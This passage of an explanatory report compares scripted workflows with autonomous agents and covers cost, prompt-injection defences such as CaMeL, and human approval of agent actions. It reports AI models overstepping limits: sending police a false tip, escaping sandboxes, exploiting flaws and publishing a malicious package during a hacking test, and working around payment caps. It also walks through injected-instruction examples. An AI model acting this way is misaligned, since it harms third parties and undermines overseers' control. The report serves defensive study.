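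With Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, each design completed the same 15 files in 69 minutes. The parallel design cost $43.68 and the simple loop $17.76. Every parallel agent had to read the same background material before translating a short file, which cancelled the benefit of dividing the work. The simple loop also had some luck in that notes from an earlier run helped it avoid difficult files. Without those notes, it cost $1.88 per file, still well below the parallel design's $2.91. Most of these configurations had only one to three runs, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

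The same study also compared limits set in prompts with limits enforced in code. When Claude Code's instructions set a limit of 30 iterations, one agent continued to 67. A harness that enforced its limits in code never exceeded them, and it cost about $1 per file with Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 is a cheaper model, but it made so many extra tool calls in that harness that it cost about $2 per file and finished three files per run, compared with 12 to 15 for Opus 5.

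#### Letting an agent change a running script

A system can also start with a script and let a model revise it during the run. In *ControlScope*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model generate programs for 585 tasks in simulated everyday apps. In the first version, each section of the program ran unchanged. In the second, the model could change the inputs of the next tool call, and in the third, it could replace the rest of the section. The three versions completed 414, 413 and 416 tasks. Even in the first version, the model could plan again after a section finished, which probably left few mistakes to correct in the other two.

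On a set of 87 household tasks in a text game, letting the model rewrite the program raised the number of successes from 85 to 87, but the system produced about 30 times as much text. On another set of 134 tasks, with a faster reviewing mode, allowing rewrites lowered the number of successes from 134 to 127. In some file-organising runs, the model replaced a program that would have worked if it had been left to finish. Allowing the model to revise the program is therefore most useful when something has clearly gone wrong.

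### What companies use

Companies that deployed these systems in 2025 mostly kept the order of the main steps fixed. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot. They use "agent" for any system that combines a model with tools to carry out several steps. Of the 20 systems in the interviews, 16 followed a structured workflow.

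Many of those 16 were mixed designs. In one system for insurance approvals, code always has the agent look up the patient's coverage, review whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identify risks, in that order, but the agent decides how to do each step. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with strict automatic checks.

In the survey, 68% of deployed systems ran for at most about 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. These figures do not measure whether the model or a script chose the steps. An agent that chooses eight actions itself and then asks for approval would count among the 68%, as would a script with eight fixed calls.

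The teams said they limited autonomy to keep their systems controllable and reliable. This is evidence of their priorities, but not of which design succeeds more often, since 75% of the interviewed teams had no formal set of test tasks. The researchers found many participants through their own contacts and looked for systems that had reached real users.

The data are also from April to November 2025, when the interviewed teams named models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Agents in Production* appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026 with the same main figures. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, so companies may let them run for longer, but a person still needs to check work that software cannot test.

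### When a workflow repays its extra engineering

The break-even formula for generated programs counted only tokens, but a shop choosing between a workflow and an agent also has to count engineering time and errors. Let *E* be the extra engineering cost of the workflow, *L* the cost of one error, c_a and c_w the running costs per task of the agent and the workflow, and q_a and q_w the shares of tasks they get right. The workflow pays for itself after

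n* = E / ((c_a − c_w) + L(q_w − q_a)) tasks.

With the averages from Kumar and colleagues, the agent costs $0.0166 per task and the workflow $0.0070. If the workflow takes $10,000 of extra engineering and errors cost nothing, it has to handle

10,000 / 0.0096 ≈ 1.04 million tasks

before it saves any money. A shop with 100 claims a day would wait more than 28 years.

If each error costs $5, the workflow's higher accuracy saves another 5 × 0.08 = $0.40 per task. The shop then breaks even after

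10,000 / 0.4096 ≈ 24,400 tasks,

or about eight months. Errors account for almost all of the saving. If model prices fell by half, the first figure would double to about 2.08 million tasks, while the second would rise only to about 24,700.

The break-even point varies widely between tasks, which an average can hide. On FinQA, where the workflow was 43 percentage points more accurate, it would break even after about 4,600 tasks if each error costs $5. On the retail test, which is closest to the shop's work, the agent was slightly more accurate, so the workflow would cost more per task and never pay for itself. The agent's lead on that test depends on about two conversations out of 54, so the shop would need to test both designs on its own messages before spending the $10,000.

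The formula assigns the same cost to every error, but a claim sent to staff unnecessarily takes a few minutes of their time, while a wrong refund loses the shop money and perhaps a customer. The shop should also add maintenance to the cost of each design, because a workflow may need new code when the policy or the order database changes.

### Task features that favour each design

| Feature | Favours a workflow | Favours an agent |
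|---|---|---|
| Steps | Nearly the same for every case | Depend on what earlier steps reveal |
| Inputs | Arrive in a known form | Vary widely or leave out information |
| Feedback | Mistakes stay hidden | Tests or error messages reveal mistakes in time to fix them |
| Number of tasks | High, with a stable process | Low, or the process changes often |
| Available model | Small or cheap | Strong and trained to use tools |
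| Cost and time per case | Must be low and predictable | Can vary |

Scripts have the clearest advantage in routine work on a stable website. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared conventional scripted automation with an agent on one healthcare portal. The two completed the process equally often, but the script classified medical exams with 98.9% accuracy and the agent with 96.5%. The agent's accuracy also changed by 3.5 percentage points between two rounds with the same patients.

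An agent is most useful when it can try something and inspect the result. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), Qwen models with more than 2 billion parameters passed 24 to 65 percentage points more tasks when they could work with files in a loop than when they could only chat. A scripted workflow could also have run code and returned the errors, so part of the gain comes from access to files rather than from the freedom to choose steps.

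Retries can also help an agent find items that a single fixed pass would miss, but the results still need checking. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026), a fixed workflow recorded 158 datasets mentioned in research papers, while agents that retried poor results recorded 165 to 168. Without a complete list of the correct datasets, nobody could tell how many of the extra ones were right.

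Which design scores higher on the same questions can depend on the strength of the model. *OOPMAS* (2026) compared one fixed workflow with a system in which a model writes new agents and a new workflow for each question. With the small GPT-5-nano, the fixed workflow scored 65.4% and the generated workflows 51.0%, because the model's code was unreliable. With GPT-5.2, the generated workflows scored 92.4%, about 27 points more than the fixed one. A team that replaces its model should therefore repeat the comparison and test whether old parts of its harness still help.

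The shop can use both designs. Its script can handle claims about orders with one shipment and pass the rest to an agent instead of straight to staff, while code keeps control of the payments. After a few weeks, the shop can count how many claims reach the agent. If only a few do, the agent's higher cost per claim hardly matters. If most do, the shop should look at what they have in common and either add a branch for them or stop maintaining the script.

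## Harmful actions and injected instructions

The break-even calculation for the shop charged $5 for every error. That is reasonable if the worst mistake is a wrong refund, but an agent with wider access can make far more expensive ones. Suppose a system takes action *a* with probability P(a), and the action causes a loss of C(a). The expected loss per run is

Σ P(a) · C(a),

and the worst possible loss is the largest C(a) among the actions the system can take. A better model makes harmful actions less probable. To rule one out completely, a developer has to make it impossible through the harness or the system's permissions.

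Suppose a model swaps two digits and writes order number 5313 instead of 5133. How much harm this error does depends on what happens to the model's output.

| Use of the model's output | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A draft that staff read | Someone notices the wrong order and corrects it |
| A refund request that code checks | The code rejects it, because order 5313 belongs to another customer |
| A command that runs on the order database | The agent changes or deletes another customer's record |

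The shop's refund script can only pay a refund of up to $100, pass the case to staff, or send a reply. If the shop receives 100 claims a day, the script can pay out at most $10,000 a day, even if the model misreads every message. The replies could also embarrass the shop, since the model writes them freely.

An agent with a shell, the company's passwords and internet access has no such ceiling. It could delete the order database, publish customers' addresses or break into the systems of a company the shop has never dealt with. The $100 limit constrains the agent only if code enforces it on every way of accessing the money. The agent would do none of these things on most runs, but the shop has to plan for the possibility that it will.

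### Mistakes, shortcuts and manipulation

An agent can cause harm by mistake, for example by refunding the lamp instead of the vase. It can also work around a restriction to complete its task. If the payment tool rejects a $140 refund, the agent might pay $70 twice, because the customer is entitled to the money and nobody told it not to split payments. Finally, someone can manipulate the agent through text it reads, which is called prompt injection.

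Anthropic observes that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions nobody thought to write down. An instruction not to split payments would address one such workaround, but code that adds up all refunds for an order would stop the second payment whether the cause was a mistake, a shortcut or an attacker. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox has the same advantage, as Willison (2026) highlights in a post about Anthropic's methods.

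### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

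The agent could reach any public website. The damage was limited because the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators, both of which were outside Anthropic's control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police learned of the test only about two months later and criticised the delay. This case looks more like a mistake than a shortcut, since the model broke no explicit rule. It also shows the weakness of a list of prohibited actions, which has to anticipate every harmful one. A list of permitted actions would have blocked the form by default.

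Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of case and three others, in which Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on access to data, and got around limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

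#### Hacking exercises that reached real systems

More serious incidents happened in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were told to attack targets in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards included in Anthropic's released products.

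One of the models was Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos models are the same underlying models as Fable, without its strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so organisations must apply for access. During its exercise, Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public registry of Python software. InfoQ (2026) reports that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's infrastructure. The registry's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour.

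The false information about a simulation explains only part of this behaviour. When researchers edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. But Anthropic found that the models always kept to the exercise, sometimes tried to stop and never concealed what they had done. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

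The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

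Newer models behave better in the same situations, but not reliably. Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that in replays of the earlier incidents, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to between 31% and 33% with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These scenarios come from cases where a model had already caused harm, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents cause harm in general.

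Finding such cases afterwards is difficult too. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million records, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for a Claude model to read. This second search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

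### Tests in a weakened sandbox

To measure how often models go past a restriction during ordinary work, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. Something outside each sandbox, such as a file, would help the model finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once there they misbehaved far less often than earlier models did. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less likely to escape its sandbox in Anthropic's controlled tests.

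These results do not predict how often models will escape in a real company. The tests are designed to tempt the model, which probably makes the rates higher than in ordinary work. But the model may also behave better because it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice in 43% of the transcripts in Anthropic's behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

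Simple changes to the harness made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. O'Rahilly and Kaviani described the sandbox and its rules to the model, gave it a tool for reporting weaknesses, and used a system called auto mode to check actions before they ran. With a 96% reduction, a model that had reached outside in one case out of three would do so in slightly more than one out of a hundred. A company that runs thousands of tasks a day would still see this regularly if its sandboxes had similar weaknesses, so it also has to repair the sandboxes.

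### Why models follow instructions in data

Unlike the incidents above, prompt injection involves someone trying to deceive the agent. Suppose a customer writes to the shop's agent that her vase is broken, and adds a line that looks like a note from the shop's management approving a $500 refund. The shop intended the agent to treat her message as information about a claim, but if the model treats the added line as an instruction from the shop, it may request the payment.

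The attacker can also be a third party. An agent that reads web pages, supplier emails or courier notes takes in text from people its user has never met. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. One of the files contains an instruction to send other files to the attacker.

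The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. The harness can put labels around the customer's message, but the labels and the message reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The probability of each action depends on the whole history hₜ, as defined in the first section, including any text that an attacker has put there. Training can make a model less likely to follow injected instructions, but it does not guarantee that the model will ignore them.

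Ignoring every instruction in the data would not work either. The shop's agent could complete the refund for order 5133 only by following an instruction in a tool's error message. The model therefore has to identify which instructions serve its user's purpose, and an attacker can make a harmful instruction look useful.

Developers can train models to resist attacks or use a second model to look for suspicious text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that these defences make attacks harder, but stress that neither gives a guarantee. An attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

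1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their chances may be better than this.

### Limiting what injected text can do

A stronger approach is to assume that attacks on the model will sometimes succeed, and to design the system so that a successful attack can do little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once a model has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that move towards this goal by restricting what the agent can do.

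#### Choosing from a fixed list

In the strictest design, the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions, code carries out that action, and the model never sees the result. For the shop, the list might be "start a refund check", "ask for the order number" and "pass to staff". Text in the order record or a courier's note cannot influence the model, because the model never reads it. The customer's message can still make the model choose the wrong action, but only from the list, and code checks the order before paying a refund.

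The design loses much of an agent's flexibility. It would not have found the vase in order 5133, because the model would never have seen the two shipments. It also rejects legitimate requests that no developer anticipated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues still suggest a version of it for a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot, where most requests are predictable. They add that the chatbot should have no access to other customers' data during a conversation, so that even a successful attack cannot return someone else's order.

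#### Fixing the plan first

The model can instead write a plan from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. If an employee asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss, the plan has two steps: read the calendar, then send an email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change the text of the email, because the second step uses whatever the first returned.

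This works well when the request determines the steps, but badly when the next step depends on what the agent finds, which is the main reason to use an agent. A plan that assumes one shipment per order would fail on order 5133 in the same way as the original refund script.

When a model plans from a user's request, the plan is only as trustworthy as that request. This is a problem for a shop whose assistant answers customers, because a customer may well have a reason to attack it, whereas an employee has no reason to attack her own assistant. An instruction injected into the customer's message can get into the plan itself. The shop should therefore write the plan in advance and take only the details from the message, which makes the system a workflow.

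#### A reader that cannot act

A third design, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software passes the quarantined model's answers between steps as named variables. For example, the privileged model can request an email to the address stored in `$VAR` without receiving the address, so a malicious instruction stored there cannot influence the privileged model.

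The reader's answer can also be safe to show if code limits its form. In the mixed refund script, for example, code accepts only a shipment number from the customer's order. A manipulated agent could choose the $60 lamp instead of the $30 vase, but the customer could get the same refund by falsely claiming that the lamp was broken.

The same idea limits the damage from a bad message in a large batch. If a separate model call reads each of the shop's 400 claims and returns only a shipment number and a category, an instruction in one claim cannot affect the other 399. If a single agent reads all the claims in one context, that instruction could affect how it handles the rest. But as with a team of workers, no single call has the information to detect a pattern across several claims.

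The shop also has to decide what the model that writes the final reply can read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend removing the customer's message from the context before that step, so that she cannot make the chatbot write something embarrassing or include a malicious link. This conflicts with the earlier advice to pass her message to every later call so that no facts are lost. One compromise is to show the message to calls that return only restricted fields and keep it from the call that writes free text, though the replies will then be less personal.

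### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Separating the planner from the reader protects the choice of actions, but an attacker can still change the data those actions use. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses both problems. Suppose an employee asks for the invoice for order 5133 to go to the email address in the latest message about the order. The planning model might write this program:

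```
message = latest_message(5133)
address = reader("Find the email address", message)
invoice = get_invoice(5133)
send_email(address, invoice)
```

The planner writes the program before anything reads the message, so an instruction in the message cannot add a step. But if a stranger sent the message, the model that reads it may correctly return the stranger's address, and the program would then send the stranger a customer's invoice.

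To prevent this, CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The address's label would show that it came from the message, and the invoice's label would allow only the shop and the customer on file to read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the values and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". Here it would return "deny" for sending the invoice, because the stranger may not read it.

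*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message while allowing others because it checks the data as well as the type of action.

The guarantee covers only what the policies forbid. If a policy lets anyone read invoices, CaMeL will send them to anyone. CaMeL also cannot ensure that permitted text is true. If the program has the reader summarise a message for a manager, an attacker can still make the summary misleading. The planner can also make ordinary mistakes, such as requesting the wrong invoice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some features of Python, which CaMeL uses in restricted form, make it difficult to analyse a program before it runs and to give strong guarantees about where information flows. *CaMeLoT*, published in September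 2026, extends the system with temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events. It aims to verify plans in advance, including whether required events will eventually happen.

These protections make the system somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that work with tools and untrusted data, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. This seven-point loss is an average, and a company's own loss depends on its policies and tasks. In the invoice example, the policy would also block an invoice to a customer who had just changed her email address, and the shop would have to update her record or send the invoice by hand.

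The shop loses little from these restrictions, since it already knows which actions a refund requires. They are much harder to apply to a coding agent that has to read unfamiliar software, run it and decide what to do next. The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for such an agent shows it only a strictly formatted description of outside code, without the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. They considered it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on the language models of 2025 could offer reliable safety guarantees. Developers who want a general-purpose agent have to limit what it can reach, check its actions as it works and have a person approve the most dangerous ones.

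## Human oversight of each design

A person can check a system before, during, or after a run. With a scripted workflow, most of the useful checking happens before the run. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so more of the checking has to happen during the run.

| When | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Read the code and test each branch | Set permissions and limits, and try the agent on sample cases |
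| During the run | Decide the cases that the code sends to staff | Approve single actions, answer questions, interrupt |
| After the run | Look up which branch ran and on what values | Read the log to reconstruct what the agent did |

The original refund script has seven routes from a customer's message to an outcome. Three follow a valid first classification, three follow a valid retry, and one follows two failed attempts. A tester could try them all in an afternoon. An agent with four tools can make ten tool calls in 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million, even ignoring the values it could put into each call.

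A script can still be wrong after engineers test every route. The order with two shipments, for example, took an ordinary route but produced a refund for the wrong item. Once someone complains, though, an engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and rerun the case to confirm the repair. With an agent, she can rewrite the instructions and rerun the case many times, but this gives her only an estimate of how often it goes wrong.

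### Approval points for a refund

In a script, the developer specifies in the code which steps need human approval. The refund script already sends any damage claim outside the automatic policy to staff, and the extra line suggested earlier would also send them every order with more than one shipment. Nothing a customer writes can remove these rules.

An agent's harness has to sort each action as the model requests it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a common method, the approval gate. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) has the harness block everything on a deny list, run everything on an allow list, and ask a person about the rest. The developer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. For the shop, the result might look like this:

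| Action | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Automatic | Automatic |
| Refund within the policy, one shipment | Automatic | Automatic, after the harness checks owner, amount and age |
| Refund within the policy, several shipments | Staff decide | Staff approve the exact shipment and amount |
| Refund beyond the policy | Staff decide | Forbidden; the agent can only pass the case to staff |
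| Second refund for the same shipment | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Change to the agent's own permissions | No such action | Forbidden |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help scientists run large computing jobs. By default, the agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They need confirmation to submit a job or to write anywhere else in the user's home folder. Writing there requires confirmation because an agent that could do so freely might alter its own permission settings.

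### What the reviewer sees

Suppose the agent tries to refund the vase in order 5133, and the harness shows a staff member only the call `refund(5133, 30)`. She cannot tell whether $30 is the price of the vase or the lamp. She needs the customer's message, the two shipments and their prices on the same screen.

Most products show less than that. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt in production is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear (some reports had both problems). For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves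 it permits whatever code that file contains.

Even the exact details of a call may not be enough for a person to judge whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and the request is wrong only because of how the agent created the file several steps earlier.

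Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
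| Call, user's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers clearly made fewer unsafe approvals when they had more information, but the benefit of organising it better is less certain. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the better-organised of the last two screens, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

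Careful review also takes time. The shop's backlog of 400 claims might involve 2,000 tool calls. At 33 seconds each, a person would need more than 18 hours to approve them all. Approving only the 400 refunds would take 3.7 hours. If one order in ten has several shipments, approving only the refunds for those orders would take 22 minutes. The agent could leave them in a queue for the morning.

### How often people approve and interrupt

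The largest body of data on approval is Anthropic's data on Claude Code. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in an earlier figure. A high rate proves little by itself, since most requests are for safe, routine commands.

Anthropic ran a more informative, controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for part of the decline. Even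 so, an approval step that stops about one dangerous command in seven is a weak safeguard.

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even on the least informative screen. One likely reason is that half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, so they learned to expect them. In ordinary work, a reviewer may approve hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one appears.

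Claude Code users pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its single actions. They probably reject many plans because they disagree with the approach rather than because they see a danger, but the rejections suggest that people read plans.

Users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any program. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. A harness that treats fifty approvals of a command as lasting permission may therefore be relying on approvals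 that the user gave out of fatigue.

Experienced users let an agent run without approving each step more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their Claude Code sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

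People seem to interrupt agents more to improve the work than to keep it safe. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). None of the common reasons was specifically to prevent harm. Interruption also works only if there is time for it. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a file, but a shop employee who sees "Paid" in the log is too late to stop the payment.

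The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic does not know whether Claude Code asked at the right moments.

### Automatic approval

Because people approve almost every request, Anthropic has given much of the job of reviewing actions to software. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Actions that only read or search run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo with version control. A language model classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

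The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, a slower pass reasons about the action before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

The slower pass makes the system more convenient but somewhat less safe. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the fast pass alone would have wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for both passes together. But on 52 real cases where Claude went beyond what the user wanted, adding the slower pass raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a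 request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

In the August test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that the other 11% would still have run.

Prompting a person to approve each command the classifier allowed would hardly have reduced the 11% that it missed. The testers refused only six of those 116 commands, so they and the classifier together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. At their usual rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

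Results from real use show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. All these figures come from the company that sells the product. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The default and the advice are compatible if reviewers see few such requests and have time to read them.

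Permissions alone also cannot stop an agent in auto mode from doing more than the user asked. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents did this while staying within their permissions. For example, the shop's agent might look up a customer's entire order history to settle a claim about one vase, and each lookup would be on the allow list.

### Levels of autonomy

Developers have many options between approving everything and approving nothing. Researchers have ranked these options for decades, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), starting with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation are a later example.

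*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role that remains for the user and illustrates them with a request for research on the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises pages while the user directs the research |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user can edit, and shares the work; the user can take over any task |
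| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, and asks which literature deserves a closer look |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, and turns to the user only for things like a login or a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone; the user can read the log or switch the agent off |

The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task.

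They also separate autonomy from agency, a term they use for something that depends on the range of things a system can do. The refund script has high autonomy and low agency, because it pays small claims without asking anyone but can do very little else. A coding agent that has a shell but asks before every command has low autonomy and high agency. A system at a low level on the scale may therefore still be able to do a lot of harm.

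The scale needs some adjustment to fit the shop. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, which would be the customer, but the shop needs its staff to approve actions. The level also varies by action. Staff are observers for a $40 refund and approvers for a refund on an order with two shipments.

Level 4 depends on the approver paying attention. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" and ask how developers can stop a misaligned agent (one pursuing aims its user does not share) from exploiting it. They add that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task is about as risky as one that needs none. Users approve 97% of requests, so many agents nominally at level 4 probably operate close to level 5. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that it may be justified where the agent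 works in a closed environment or where a developer can show that human involvement makes the results worse.

Under one proposal, independent bodies would issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then add human help until it reached a target success rate. This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, so an agent that asks permission before every payment could receive the highest level if it succeeded in the test without help. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability.

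Developers currently publish little about the safety of their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents at level 2 or above. Thirteen were business products, typically workflow builders with agents inside individual steps. The researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries, so a company choosing among these products often cannot find out how the developer tested or confined them.

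### The argument for readable steps

If reviewers cannot examine every action, a system structure that makes mistakes easier to find would help. Ought, a research organisation, argued for this before LLM agents became common. It defines process-based systems as ones built from steps that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning in each step. Developers of outcome-based systems instead optimise the whole system for its final results.

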